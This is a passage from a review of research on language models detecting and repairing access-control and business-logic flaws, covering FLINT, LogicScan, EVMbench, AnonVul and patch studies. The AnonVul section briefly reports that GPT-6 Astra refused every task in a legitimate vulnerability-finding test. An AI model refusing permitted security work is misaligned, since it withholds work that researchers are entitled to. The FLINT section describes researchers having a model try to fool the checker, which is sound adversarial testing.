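The program then returns its objections to the model, which can point to overlooked checks. A check offered at this stage must be proved before it counts. On the known flaws, this step removed three false alarms and no correct reports.

The model can also answer that no check is necessary, but this only moves the finding further down the report. In one online-shop platform, staff with permission to manage customers could edit any user's account, including an administrator's. The route checked that staff had this permission but not that the account belonged to a customer. The model answered that the second check was unnecessary, but the flaw stayed in the report.

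Yang and colleagues tested the arrangement by supplying 2,926 false claims about checks. None led FLINT to clear an access known to be unguarded. They also had a model try to get unguarded accesses cleared. Its first attempt succeeded with 3 of 34 known flaws, and the researchers tightened the rules in response. Later attempts exposed more gaps, the last in a version the team had considered final. A FLINT proof is therefore only as reliable as the program's rules about what counts as a check, and those rules were still changing.

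If the model doesn't list an access, the program never examines it. A larger model from the same developer, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, listed no accesses in 22 of 141 cases, compared with 6 for the smaller model that FLINT normally uses. The researchers had written their instructions with the smaller model, which may explain some of the difference.

### FLINT against the same model alone

The main test uses 69 pairs from 35 repositories. Each pair is a route before and after a public fix. A method tells a pair apart if it flags the vulnerable version and not the fixed one. All the methods below use the same DeepSeek model. The percentages are averages over repositories, because one repository supplied 15 of the pairs.

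| Method | Vulnerable versions flagged | Fixed versions flagged | Pairs told apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone, given the same code excerpt | 46.7% | 11.1% | 36.7% |
| Model's two lists, with its checks taken largely on trust | 71.0% | 36.9% | 38.8% |
| FLINT | 85.2% | 27.2% | 62.8% |
| FLINT, highest-ranked findings only | 47.9% | 4.5% | 46.2% |
| Claude Code, with the whole repository | 91.9% | 12.3% | 79.6% |
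| Codex, with the whole repository | 97.1% | 22.9% | 74.3% |

FLINT flagged 85.2% of the vulnerable versions, while the model alone flagged 46.7%. In the second row, where the model's claims about checks were accepted largely without proof, the same lists were hardly better than the model alone at distinguishing the two versions in a pair. Proving the claims raised the share of distinguished pairs from 38.8% to 62.8%.

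But FLINT also flagged 27.2% of the fixed versions. Some of these false alarms follow from the design, because a correct repair stays flagged unless the program can prove that it works. A maintainer who reads only the highest-ranked findings would see about as many of the real flaws as the model finds on its own, with fewer than half the false alarms.

The coding agents did better than FLINT at telling pairs apart. They ran on the same model, so the figure of 46.7% understates what that model can do with access to the rest of the application. The agents also handled convincing but ineffective checks well. Yang and colleagues altered real fixes so that a check remained but the original flaw returned. Of 31 such routes, the model alone flagged 14, FLINT 24, Claude Code 27 and Codex 30. The model thus seems to trust such checks partly because it sees too little code, and an agent that can look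 up where a value comes from may notice the problem without a formal proof.

FLINT does have some advantages. Claude Code cost four to five times as much per route, and nothing prevents an agent from dismissing a correct suspicion. On 41 routes with flaws that FLINT's developers had found, FLINT identified the faulty access in 28, Codex in 23 and Claude Code in 21. But a test set the developers collected themselves is likely to suit FLINT. They also refined the system while running it on all of these test sets, so its scores on unfamiliar code may be lower.

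The new discoveries are harder to dispute. FLINT found 112 previously unreported flaws in 44 of 57 popular open-source applications. The researchers confirmed each flaw on their own copy of the application, using two accounts with the lowest suitable privileges. They reported all of the flaws to the developers. They name Mattermost, a workplace messaging program, as one application whose developers have confirmed the flaw.

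In 40 of the 112 cases, the code had no check. In 41, it checked the wrong object, and in 12 it let the person making the request choose whose permissions it would check. Most of the rest had a check that didn't stop the request, was too weak or covered only some of the objects. Semgrep's 63 examples of flaws that Mythos missed were similar, so ineffective checks appear to be a large part of the problem in real applications, not just in tests that researchers design to mislead models.

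### When the developer wanted something unusual

The scores of the two systems can't be compared directly. In the test on pairs, FLINT was given the route to examine, while ABSENTIA had to find it first. When the route was on its map, ABSENTIA reported 19 of 27 flaws (70%). On fixed versions, ABSENTIA loses credit only if it reports the same flaw again, whereas any finding in the route counts against FLINT. The more important difference between the systems is what each one assumes.

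FLINT assumes that every object a request can select needs a check that ties it to the caller. If the invoicing company lets everyone with a login read every invoice, a route without that check is correct, but FLINT will report it. FLINT can also miss flaws. If invoices are meant to be private to each employee, a query that returns only invoices from the caller's own company is still too permissive, but FLINT can accept it as a valid check because it depends on who the caller is. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that how much authority a check confers depends on the application's policy, part of which their program has to assume without verification.

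Across five complete applications, 49% of the 786 routes received at least one definite finding. The researchers read the 24 findings that the model had conceded and described an attack for. Eight were real or plausible, seven had little impact and nine were mistaken, five of those because the developers had intended the access. In one application, the model declared many routes public by design, and those routes account for 111 of the 156 findings it classed as unnecessary across all five applications. The model may well have inferred the developers' intention correctly there, but FLINT's design allows this to change only the order of the report.

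FLINT infers what a particular application requires only by comparing similar routes. If at least two similar routes have a stricter proven check on the same type of object, it asks the model whether the route in question should have that check too. This is how it found the flaw in Mattermost that let people restore a deleted comment they didn't own, although editing or deleting a comment required ownership. The method resembles Engler and colleagues' search for inconsistencies, except that a check has to be proved before it counts as part of the pattern. It is a small supplement to FLINT's main analysis and found none of the 20 new flaws that the main analysis had missed.

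ABSENTIA has no fixed policy, so if the code suggests that colleagues share invoices, the model can write that down as the guarantee and report only routes that give outsiders access. The model could also write down the wrong guarantee, and the error could go unnoticed because no later step compares the guarantee with anything except the code it came from.

Liu and colleagues provide some evidence of how often models get a policy wrong. They analyzed 2,735 patches that models had written for known access-control flaws, counting only patches that could be applied and compiled. In 23.4% of them, the new check implemented a wrong or incomplete policy, for example by omitting an exception for administrators. This was the most common kind of failure, even though the models had a description of the flaw, which ABSENTIA's agents don't have. Only 6.0% of the patches put a check in the wrong place.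 Among patches whose format the models had been able to correct, policy errors fell from 31.6% to 18.3% once the models could request more files. A language model sorted the failures into types, and on policy errors it agreed with the majority of three human reviewers in 92.6% of a sample.

The choice of system also affects how a maintainer deals with a false alarm. An ABSENTIA report begins with a sentence such as "an invoice is returned only to its owner", and someone who knows that the company shares its invoices can reject the report after reading that line. A FLINT report identifies an access for which FLINT could not prove that there was a sufficient check, so the maintainer has to work out whether the application needed one.

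## Can models infer rules about money, quantities and the order of steps?

FLINT and ABSENTIA look for access rules, which a single request can break. Other business rules concern totals or the order of events, and someone can break these using only steps the software is supposed to allow. *Refunded but Rewarded* (Rashid and Rath, 2026) describes a payment card's cashback program in which customers kept the cashback on purchases they had returned for a full refund.

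### A rule that no single step breaks

Suppose a shop takes 20 off any order over 100, and its code works out the discount only when a customer adds an item. A customer adds a lamp for 70 and a cushion for 40, then removes the cushion:

| Step | Item total | Discount | To pay | Does the rule hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add the lamp | 70 | 0 | 70 | yes |
| Add the cushion | 110 | 20 | 90 | yes |
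| Remove the cushion | 70 | 20 | 50 | no |

Customers may add items, receive discounts and remove items, so checking each request separately reveals nothing wrong. The relation permitted(user, object) can't express the broken rule either, because it has no place for totals or history. The rule is an invariant on the basket:

discount = 20 if the item total is over 100, otherwise 0

To infer the invariant, a reader has to connect the code that grants the discount with the code that removes items, which contains no reference to discounts. Searching for violations by trying sequences of operations is slow, because an application with 10 operations has 10⁴ = 10,000 possible four-step sequences. A reader who has the invariant can instead check whether each of the 10 operations could make it false.

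The intended rule may also be less clear than it looks. Suppose the customer pays 90 for both items and later returns the cushion. The shop could refund the full 40, leaving the customer with a lamp for 50. It could withdraw the discount and refund 20, so the lamp costs its usual 70. Or it could spread the discount over both items and refund 32.73, so the lamp costs 57.27. A real shop might choose any of these, and the basket code doesn't show which one the owner wanted.

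Some rules about money don't depend on what the developer wanted. *NumScout* (2025) describes accounting errors in which a program adds a fee to a user's balance instead of deducting it, or adds up amounts in different units. Adding dollars to euros without converting them is wrong in any program, so a tool that tracks units can catch mixed units without knowing what the program is for.

### Smart contracts and the first tools

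Most measurements of how well models handle business rules come from smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a shared public ledger called a blockchain. Researchers can read the code of many contracts and see in the ledger how much money a flaw cost. *LLMs as verification oracles for Solidity* (2025), which studies the main language for these contracts, reports that logic errors cause the vast majority of losses from real attacks.

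In the first tools, people supplied the rules. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *GPTScan*, described ten types of logic flaw by hand, each as a situation and a faulty property of the code. GPT-3.5 looked for functions that matched these descriptions, and ordinary program analysis checked the details. On 72 audited projects, GPTScan found 40 of 48 flaws of these types (83.33%) at 57.14% precision. The program analysis was especially important for the order of steps, because GPT-3.5 struggled with the concept of "before". For one type of flaw, in which a contract updates balances before recording what each user is owed, GPT-3.5 matched 49 functions and the order check kept only one. Current models are far stronger than GPT-3.5 and may not share this difficulty.

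In *PropertyGPT*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 adapt rules that experts had written for similar code, and used a prover to check whether the new code obeyed them. The adapted rules covered 80% of 90 rules that experts had written for the test code, at 64% precision. The method detected 26 of 37 known flaws and attacks. The researchers note that the extra rules, which counted against precision, were generally true of the code. But code can have a property by accident, so this doesn't show that the developers intended those rules. Models can also write rules that make no sense, which *Towards LLM-assisted High-Quality Property Generation for Solidity Smart Contracts* (2026) calls "bogus properties".

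### Borrowing rules from established contracts

*LogicScan* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes the rules from other contracts instead of from experts. Its motivating case is Euler Finance, a lending service that lost about $197 million in March 2023. Borrowers on such a service deposit collateral, which the service can sell if their debts grow too large. One of Euler's functions let users donate part of their deposits to the service's reserves. It checked that they had enough to donate, but not that the remainder still covered their debts. Another lending contract checks that the remaining collateral covers the debt before every withdrawal, which also reduces collateral. Gao and colleagues reason that if most established contracts check a condition before a certain kind of action, the condition is probably a business rule.

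LogicScan first builds a collection of such conditions. The researchers kept 43,749 of 817,772 contracts on the Ethereum blockchain, choosing ones that had been running for a long time and had handled many transactions. They grouped these by words in their names, such as "Pool" or "Vault". A small language model writes a one-sentence summary of each public function and lists the conditions that the code explicitly checks. The researchers instruct the model not to add conditions that the code ought to check but doesn't, and a separate program rejects the list if its length doesn't match the number of checks in the code.

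To audit a new contract, LogicScan takes each public function and retrieves the five functions from the same group whose summaries are most similar. If at least three of the five check a condition, it becomes a reference invariant. A larger model then compares the new function with these invariants and judges whether anything missing matters. For example, if three of five established shops recalculate the discount after removing an item, LogicScan would check whether a new shop does too.

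This resembles Engler and colleagues' majority vote, but LogicScan takes the votes from other programs, so it can detect a check that a developer forgot everywhere in their own code.

Gao and colleagues tested LogicScan on contracts that attackers had exploited (DeFiHacks), on flaws from public audit competitions (Web3Bugs), and on widely used contracts that they assumed to be sound (Top200):

| Test set | Flaws found | False alarms | Precision | Recall |
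|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeFiHacks | 66 of 70 | 19 | 77.6% | 94.3% |
| Web3Bugs | 111 of 134 | 56 | 66.5% | 82.8% |
| Both together | 177 of 204 | 75 | 70.2% | 86.8% |
| Top200 | none to find | 18 | – | – |

On the first two sets, GPT-5.2 working alone found 95 flaws and raised 423 false alarms, with a precision of about 18% on each set. GPTScan found only 24 of the flaws in this version of Web3Bugs, a recall of 17.9%. GPTScan's own test had counted only the ten types of flaw on its hand-written list, so the tool worked well for those types but missed most flaws of other types.

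It is unclear how much of LogicScan's advantage comes from the borrowed rules. Like ABSENTIA, LogicScan directs the model to every public function, which probably raises recall by itself. Gao and colleagues also tested simpler versions, but reported only how often these raised false alarms on sound code. On DeFiHacks, a version that showed the model just the new function and the similar ones had a false-alarm rate of 47%. Adding the rest of the relevant code from the new contract reduced this to 21.3%, and adding the majority vote reduced it to 12.8%. Three quarters of the improvement thus came from showing the model more of the new contract. Every version used the borrowed examples, so the test doesn't measure how well the system works without them. The flaws were also public, and descriptions of some may have been in the models' training data.

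### What the usual rule is evidence of

The borrowed invariants describe what contracts of a certain kind usually guarantee, but the author of a new contract may have intended something else. Legitimate departures from the usual design were the main cause of LogicScan's false alarms, accounting for 38 of the 75 on the two sets with known flaws. Another 13 concerned checks that the contract made elsewhere, and seven protections built into the programming language.

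In one of the 38, a contract for digital collectibles let owners authorize someone to manage their tokens. Most such contracts forbid owners to name themselves, but this one allowed it. This is harmless because owners already control their own tokens, and the published standard permits it. Gao and colleagues point out that newer versions of a widely used library have made a similar change. Most contracts may therefore have the restriction because they copied it from an older version, and their agreement would then reflect one decision by the library's developers rather than many separate ones.

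Borrowed rules can also cause a tool to miss flaws. If a lending service promises never to lend more than half of its deposits, and no similar service makes that promise, LogicScan has no rule for detecting code that breaks it. LogicScan would also treat a mistake that most established contracts share as correct. Selecting old and busy contracts makes this less likely but doesn't rule it out. Euler's contract, for example, held at least $197 million while it lacked a basic check.

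The evidence is strongest when the activity leaves the developer little choice. A lender that lets borrowers withdraw their collateral while they are still in debt will lose money, so nearly any lender wants the check that Euler lacked. The cushion refund is different, because this shop might have chosen to be generous even if most shops withdrew the discount. Gao and colleagues treat a missing invariant as a reason for a person to review the code, which suits both cases.

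### Which flaws in contracts do models miss?

The best-known benchmark for auditing contracts is EVMbench, which OpenAI released in February 2026 with the investment firm Paradigm and the security company OtterSec. It contains 120 flaws from 40 audited projects, and the best agent found 45.6% of them. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (Peng, Wu and Zhou, 2026) repeated the test with 26 combinations of models, settings and scaffolds. The best result was 47.5%, from Claude Opus 4.6. Zhou works for BlockSec, which sells contract audits, so it has an interest in showing that people are still needed.

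Neither overall score separates business rules from other flaws, but the results for individual projects give some indication of how agents handle each. Agents did best on projects with familiar problems such as missing access checks, and averaged 88% on two of them. They averaged 4% or less on the four hardest projects, where the flaws involved subtle rounding errors, records that became inconsistent over several steps, and rules specific to one project. Elsewhere, all 26 configurations missed a flaw in which a calculation rounded in the wrong direction. The pattern is suggestive at best, because it comes from a few projects that Peng and colleagues singled out after seeing the scores.

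LogicScan has a similar weakness. It examines one function call at a time, so it misses rounding errors that are too small to matter in one calculation but add up over many. The invariant here concerns the total after many trades, and each individual trade looks correct.

Peng and colleagues also collected 22 attacks that happened after the release of every model they tested, so the models couldn't have memorized them. Each involved a single "logic flaw", a term they use broadly. Claude Opus 4.6 found 13 of the 20 for which it received a grade (65%). The six flaws that nearly every agent found include a multiplication whose result is too large for the program to store, which is an error in almost any program. All eight agents missed the same four flaws, and only one agent found each of five others. These nine typically depended on how several contracts interact or on what one project assumes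 about another. The 65% therefore probably overstates how well these models inferred business rules. Both test sets measure only recall, so false alarms don't lower an agent's score.

### Ordinary applications

There is much less evidence about shops, booking sites and other ordinary web applications. In GitHub's audit, for example, the model classified only six findings as business-logic vulnerabilities.

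Some tools leave the inference to a person. *CrawLLMentor* (Romandini, Capacci and Montanari) describes a program that explores a website as a visitor would, by clicking buttons and filling in forms. GPT-4o mini describes what each page and element is for, and the program maps the pages and the actions that connect them. It marks the parts that seem risky, such as a shopping cart or a request containing a quantity, so that a tester knows where to look. The marked map could help a tester notice that removing an item leads back to a basket with a discount. But the evaluation consists of demonstrations, with no recall, precision or count of flaws found. The published examples show a login form and a request containing a user's login details, neither of which is a business-logic flaw.

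The best measurement so far is AnonVul, a benchmark of 132 real business-logic flaws that Yang, Xu and colleagues published in October (*Discovery or Memorization?*, 2026). They removed product names and other identifying details so that models couldn't recall a published flaw. Each agent had 20 minutes and $5 to find a flaw in a running application, once with the source code and once without. A hidden monitor recorded whether the agent produced the forbidden effect. The best agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.8, succeeded in 23.11% of its attempts, and all six agents together found 63 of the 132 flaws. GPT-6 Astra, a stronger model, refused every task in a smaller follow-up test, so these results don't show what the most capable models can do.

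Many of the 132 flaws concern access control. The agents' success rate was 11.7 percentage points higher on those flaws than on the rest, and 11.9 points lower on flaws involving workflows than on the rest. These gaps are large given that the average success rate is only 14.6%. They are the most direct evidence that models have more trouble with rules about the order of steps than with rules about access, although they come from single attempts at a modest number of flaws.

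Yang, Xu and colleagues read all 1,353 failed attempts and attributed 34.6% of them to a failure to infer the rule, the most common cause. The share was 59.1% for Opus 4.8, while weaker models more often failed for practical reasons, such as repeating the same fruitless test. The order of steps also matters during testing, because each step changes the application. In one run, an agent was testing whether one user could delete another's passkey, a credential used in place of a password. It first deleted the passkey as its owner, so there was no passkey left for the other user to try to delete.

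When the researchers restored the product names for 20 of the flaws, the success rate rose from 21.25% to 40.83%. The agents failed to infer the rule in only 4.9% of the remaining failures. Part of the gain came from memory, since the agents mentioned known or suspected vulnerabilities of the product in 24.2% of these runs. But a name is also fair evidence of what an application is for, and developers checking their own software would know it. The anonymized score may therefore understate how well a model would infer the rules in normal use.

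Models can at least propose rules about sequences and totals when asked. *AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had a model derive rules for AI customer-service agents at a simulated airline, shop and telephone company. The model read each agent's instructions and tool descriptions, and added rules from general knowledge. It had to consider whether one action makes a later one invalid, and whether actions that are acceptable individually could exceed a limit together, such as several compensation vouchers for the same incident. It produced 551 rules. In tests, the agents broke 89 of them with one underlying model and 121 with another, and about 60% of the runs with a violation left no trace of it in the final records.

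Those counts assume that the rules are right. AgenTest discards a rule drawn from general knowledge if it depends on a concept that the system doesn't have, such as a passenger being "eligible" for a flight when the system doesn't record eligibility. This filter ensures that a test could detect a violation, but not that the company wants the rule. For example, an airline might issue two vouchers for one incident on purpose.

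Outside web applications, *Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) reports using formal models, built with help from a language model, to find 30 previously unknown logic flaws across 28 makers of internet-connected devices. This shows the approach can find real flaws, but doesn't show what share of them it finds.

Developers can also state the rules themselves. With *Anota* (2025), they add short annotations describing the intended policy to the code, and a tool reports violations while the program runs. The work has led to 17 entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. An annotation stating the discount rule would expose the faulty basket even if the developer had never thought about removing items. It wouldn't specify how much to refund for the cushion unless the developer had decided that too.

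## Who decides what was intended, and how do models misread it?

If developers write their rules down, as they do with Anota, anyone can check a reported flaw against them. Most tests of language models have no written rules, so researchers have checked the models' answers against the developers' later fix, the maintainers' reply to a report, an outside reviewer's judgment or another model's verdict. Every recall or precision figure depends on one of these sources, any of which can be wrong about what the developers intended.

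### When the answer key is a fix

Anthropic graded its 21 old bugs by comparing each program before and after the fix, and the paired tests of ABSENTIA and FLINT also treat the fixed version as correct. This is reasonable if the fix restored a rule the developers already had, but some fixes introduce a new rule.

OpenEMR, a program for managing medical records, may be an example. Liu and colleagues describe a flaw in a page that produces patient reports. A complete repair had to add a permission check and also take the permission away from two groups of staff, Front Office and Accounting. One model's patch added only the check, so both groups kept the permission and could still open the reports. Liu and colleagues say the model had seen too little of the program to understand its permission system. But before the fix, that system gave both groups the permission, so a model that read all of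 it could reasonably have inferred that Front Office staff were supposed to see the reports. The developers may have set up the groups carelessly or may have changed their minds, and the fix would look the same in either case.

A fix can also fail to enforce the intended rule. Of the 46 official fixes that Liu and colleagues tested, five failed. One was supposed to stop OpenEMR patients from opening each other's appointments. It looked up the requested appointment's position in the patient's own list, counting from 0, but treated position 0 as "not found", so patients couldn't open the first appointment on their list. The error remained for nearly two years. Another fix used the wrong name for a permission and stopped physicians from writing prescriptions. Three fixes in Usememos, a note-taking program, left the reported flaw at least partly unfixed. If a benchmark treated those three versions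 as correct, a model would lose credit for reporting a flaw that was still there.

Developers also fix only the flaws they have noticed. In 2023, the maintainers of Apache InLong, which moves data between systems, added a missing check to three operations but not to a closely related fourth. They fixed the fourth in June 2026, after Liu and colleagues reported it. Until then, a benchmark based on the 2023 fix would have counted a correct report about the fourth operation as a false alarm.

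### What developers count as a bug

Research that predates language models showed that a change to a program is weak evidence that the old version was wrong. In *It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, Herzig, Just and Zeller (2013) read 7,401 reports that developers had marked as fixed in the issue trackers of five open-source Java projects. Of the reports filed as bugs, 33.8% had led to something other than a correction of faulty code. Developers improved something that already worked in 9.0% of cases, changed the documentation in 5.1%, and added a feature in 3.9%. The rest of the 33.8% involved reorganizing code and other tasks. In one case, a user of the web server Tomcat complained that it ignored a setting. The documentation had misspelled the setting's name, so the developers corrected the documentation and left the program unchanged.

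The 33.8% overstates how often people disagree about what a program should do, because many issue trackers label every new report a bug by default and developers rarely correct the label. But Herzig and colleagues suspect that the main cause of the wrong labels is a difference in perspective. Users tend to report as a bug anything that conflicts with their expectations or the documentation, while developers judge the program by what they know of its design. Developers also disagree among themselves.

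The researchers' classification is open to dispute too. They count a change that brings an existing feature into line with its specification as an improvement, but a tester who judges correctness by the specification would call the old behavior a bug. Two of the researchers separately classified 3,093 reports that seemed mislabeled and disagreed on 340 (11%), even though both followed the same written rules.

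### When maintainers answer that the behavior is intended

Maintainers usually know the most about what their software is for, but they may change their first answer about what was intended. In November 2025, Truffle Security, which makes a scanner for leaked credentials, reported a problem with Google's API keys, the strings that identify a customer's project to Google's services. Leon's *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* describes how Google had told developers for years that the keys weren't secret, so many websites published them. After Google introduced its Gemini AI service, some of the same keys also gave access to private data there.

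Truffle Security reported to Google on November 21 that public Google keys could open private data through Gemini. Four days later, Google replied that the behavior was intended. On December 1, Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own websites, and the next day Google reclassified the report as a bug and raised its severity. In January 2026, Google classified it as a privilege escalation, a flaw that gives someone more access than they should have. A benchmark that treated Google's replies as the correct answers would have scored the same report as a false alarm in November and a real flaw in December. Google had intended the keys to be public and had built Gemini to accept them, but perhaps nobody had decided whether a public key should open private data.

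Lovable, a Swedish company whose customers build applications by describing them to an AI, changed its intended rule for who could read customers' chats. In April 2026, the technology news site The Stack reported that any user could read other customers' conversations with the AI, some of which contained passwords and other credentials. Lovable said this access had once been deliberate. Until May 2025, marking a project "public" published both its code and its chats. Many customers had thought "public" applied only to the finished application, so by December Lovable had made projects and chats private by default. In February 2026, while reorganizing its permissions, it accidentally made the chats of public projects readable again.

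Researchers reported that chats in Lovable's public projects were visible through HackerOne, a service that screens vulnerability reports for companies. According to Lovable, the reviewers closed the reports because they believed the company intended the chats to be visible. This had been true a few months earlier. A model that learned about Lovable from older documentation could easily make the same mistake. Lovable made the chats private again after a researcher publicized the problem.

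Maintainers may also have reasons to favor a particular answer. They can avoid an embarrassing announcement by calling a behavior intended, and they may find it easier to accept a small change than to argue about whether the old behavior was wrong.

### Outside reviewers and other models

A model's score can depend heavily on what counts as confirming a flaw. Claude Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible vulnerabilities in 281 open-source projects, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*. Outside security firms reviewed 1,900 of these and judged 1,726 (90.8%) to be real. By May 22, 2026, maintainers had received 1,596 reports and acknowledged 1,451, but only 97 fixes had reached the projects. If only a fix counted as confirmation, about 6% of those 1,596 reports would be scored as correct.

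The 6% is a poor measure of the model, because maintainers need time to write fixes, and Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check the reports. But the 91% may not apply to flaws that depend on an unwritten rule, because the reviewers were judging vulnerabilities in general, many of which are errors in any program. In the Python study by Maaz and colleagues, reviewers had to work out what each function was supposed to do, and they agreed only modestly more often than chance.

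Using another model's verdict as the answer key takes the least effort and makes it possible to grade thousands of answers. The model that classified failed repairs for Liu and colleagues always agreed with the majority of the human reviewers on whether a repair covered every faulty operation. Agreement was lowest, but still good, on whether the repair enforced the right rule, where the model disagreed with the majority in eight of 108 cases. But the model was using detailed criteria from Liu and colleagues to judge repairs to known flaws, which is easier than deciding whether an unfamiliar application has a flaw at all.

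A model acting as judge may also make the same assumptions as the model it judges. If both assume that invoices are private, the judge will confirm a false alarm about a company that shares its invoices on purpose. Their agreement then adds no independent evidence about what the company wants.

Models sometimes disagree about intent. The security vendor Echo compared three models, starting with 446 findings (*Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities*, IT Business Net, November 18, 2026). Echo reduced these to 121 distinct issues by removing repeated reports, issues that an attacker couldn't reach, documented behavior and other false alarms. The article gives no separate count for documented behavior, so the 325 removed findings, many of which may have been repeats, don't show how often the models mistook an intended feature for a flaw.

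Models disagreed about whether one issue in a widely used JavaScript package was a vulnerability. GLM-5.3 rated it critical and Mythos rated it high, while GPT-5.6 Sol considered it documented behavior and not a vulnerability. After testing, Echo rated it low. That is closer to GPT-5.6 Sol's view, but testing how much harm a behavior can do doesn't establish whether the developers intended it. Documentation doesn't fully settle this either, since developers sometimes document a weakness they would prefer not to have. Models in the study often got severity wrong. They rated 45% of the 121 issues high or critical, but only 26% kept such a rating after testing.

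### Data that was meant to be public

In the November 2025 test of coding agents, Semgrep repeatedly saw false alarms about data that the developers had published on purpose, such as public profiles and shared resources. The agents were right that changing a number in the web address retrieved someone else's data and that no check prevented it, but they wrongly assumed that there should have been a check.

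The agents also had instructions to repair whatever they found without asking for confirmation. Suppose an agent reports a public profile page as a flaw and adds a check that the visitor owns the profile. Only the owner can then see a page that was built for everyone. A false alarm caused by misreading the code would usually do less damage. If the agent overlooks an ownership check in another file and adds a second one, the application still refuses the same people.

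Ordinary tests may catch the broken profile page, because viewing someone else's public profile is a standard use of the application. They are more likely to miss less common exceptions. For example, if the invoicing company lets an outside accountant read its invoices once a year, an owner-only check could pass every test and then block the accountant months later.

### Why a repair needs the exact rule

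Liu and colleagues argue that repair requires a more precise understanding of the policy than detection does. A tool can often detect a violation because similar routes are inconsistent, but to repair it, the tool has to determine what the policy is. They define a successful repair by two conditions. Let allowed be the requests that the code grants before the repair, and allowed′ the requests it grants afterwards:

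- Closure: for every (user, object) pair in the reported flaw, allowed′(user, object) is false.
- Preservation: whenever permitted(user, object) and allowed(user, object) are both true, allowed′(user, object) is also true.

To report a flaw, a model needs to find only one forbidden request that the code grants, but preserving the intended access depends on every request that the policy permits.

In the invoicing application, any logged-in user can read any invoice. Ana and Ben work for the same company and Chloe works elsewhere. A report that Chloe can read Ana's invoice is correct whether invoices are private to their owners or shared among colleagues. The repair depends on which rule the company wants:

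| Added check | If invoices are private to their owners | If colleagues share invoices |
|---|---|---|
| The user owns the invoice | correct | blocks 3 legitimate requests |
| The user works for the owner's company | leaves 3 violations open | correct |

With three users and four invoices, there are 12 user-invoice pairs. A policy allows or denies access for each pair, so there are 2^12 = 4,096 possible policies. The unprotected route is correct only under the policy that permits everything. To detect the flaw, a model has to rule out that policy, but to repair it, the model has to implement the right one. Most of the 4,096 policies are absurd, but usually several are sensible.

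Flaws are harder to detect when a route already has a check. A model can report that a company-wide check is too weak only if it knows that invoices are private to each employee, which is almost as much as it would need to know to write the fix.

### How well models repair access control

Liu and colleagues' 46 flaws come from applications such as OpenEMR, the file-storage program Nextcloud and the wiki program XWiki. Each model receives a description of the flaw that includes how to trigger it. To test whether the flaw has been closed, the researchers plant a unique string in the victim's data and repeat the attack. If the string appears in the attacker's response, the flaw is still open. When a flaw lets an attacker change or delete data, the researchers inspect the database. The preservation test uses the same checks for somebody who should have access.

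Each model made three attempts at every flaw. In the basic condition, it gave a single answer after seeing only the files that the official fix had changed. One scaffold told the model when its patch didn't fit the code and let it try again. With a second scaffold added, the model could request any file in the application but had to find the relevant ones itself. These are the average shares of flaws repaired:

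| Model | Single answer | With feedback on format | With feedback and file access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30.4% | 56.5% | 75.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 60.9% | 58.7% | 73.2% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 38.4% | 55.1% | 71.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.4% | 40.6% | 64.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | 41.3% | 40.6% | 63.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 36.2% | 55.8% | 62.3% |
| MiMo-V2.5 Pro | 26.1% | 39.9% | 60.1% |
| Kimi K2.7-Code | 37.7% | 62.3% | 58.0% |

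Coding agents did slightly better. Codex, running GPT-5.5, repaired 76.8% of the flaws, a little less than Claude Code running Opus 4.8.

The low scores for single answers partly reflect clerical errors. On average, 37.5% of these patches couldn't be applied to the code, often because the model had miscounted the lines it was changing. More than half of Opus 4.8's patches failed for this reason, so its 30.4% score is a poor measure of how well it understood the policy.

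File access raised the average share of attempts that blocked the attack from 56.9% to 72.4%, but it raised the share that preserved legitimate use by less than one percentage point. Most of the flaws became public around 2022, so some models may have seen the official fixes during training, but Liu and colleagues found almost no patches that matched those fixes exactly.

### Checks that enforce the wrong rule

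To find out why patches failed, Liu and colleagues asked four questions about each one. Position concerns whether the check is somewhere that can stop the request. Coverage is whether the patch protects every operation with the same flaw, such as both editing and deleting. Mechanism is whether the check works reliably, for example by using the application's permission functions correctly. Content is whether it allows and refuses the right people. A patch can fail on several of these at once:

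| Problem with the patch | All patches | Models with both scaffolds | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 6.0% | 4.4% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Coverage | 10.6% | 5.6% | 9.0% | 3.0% |
| Mechanism | 18.2% | 11.5% | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Content | 23.4% | 18.3% | 14.3% | 11.4% |

Content was the most common problem for both agents too. Of the 2,735 patches that fitted the code and compiled, 810 failed a test, and about four in five of those failures involved content. Models are better at choosing where to put a check than at writing the right rule there.

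But a content failure doesn't always mean the model misjudged the developers' intent. The category includes rules that were nearly right and patches with no meaningful rule. Some failures also came from missing information, since file access made content failures less common. With both scaffolds, the share of patches with a content problem ranged from 6.0% for GPT-5.5 to 26.5% for MiMo-V2.5 Pro.

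Sometimes a model gets the rule right but not how the application records the facts needed to apply it. In XWiki, a repair had to check whether an account was disabled before enabling it again. Kimi K2.7-Code wrote a check for a property called "disabled", which doesn't exist. XWiki sets a property called "active" to 0 for disabled accounts. The model hadn't received the file that defines this property, so it guessed a plausible name.

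The tests could also miss some wrong rules. If one test checks that Chloe can't read Ana's invoice and another checks that Ana can, an owner-only rule and a company-wide rule both pass, because neither test covers what Ben should be able to do. Liu and colleagues counted all 1,925 passing patches as correct on all four questions, so the true share of patches with the wrong rule may be higher than 23.4%.

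Most of the failed patches were too permissive. Of the 810, 588 left the attack working without disturbing legitimate use, 169 blocked the attack but also refused someone who should have had access, and 53 failed in both ways. The tests may exaggerate this imbalance, because they repeat the reported attack exactly but cover only some of the legitimate uses that a new check could break.

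## What does this ability give attackers and defenders?

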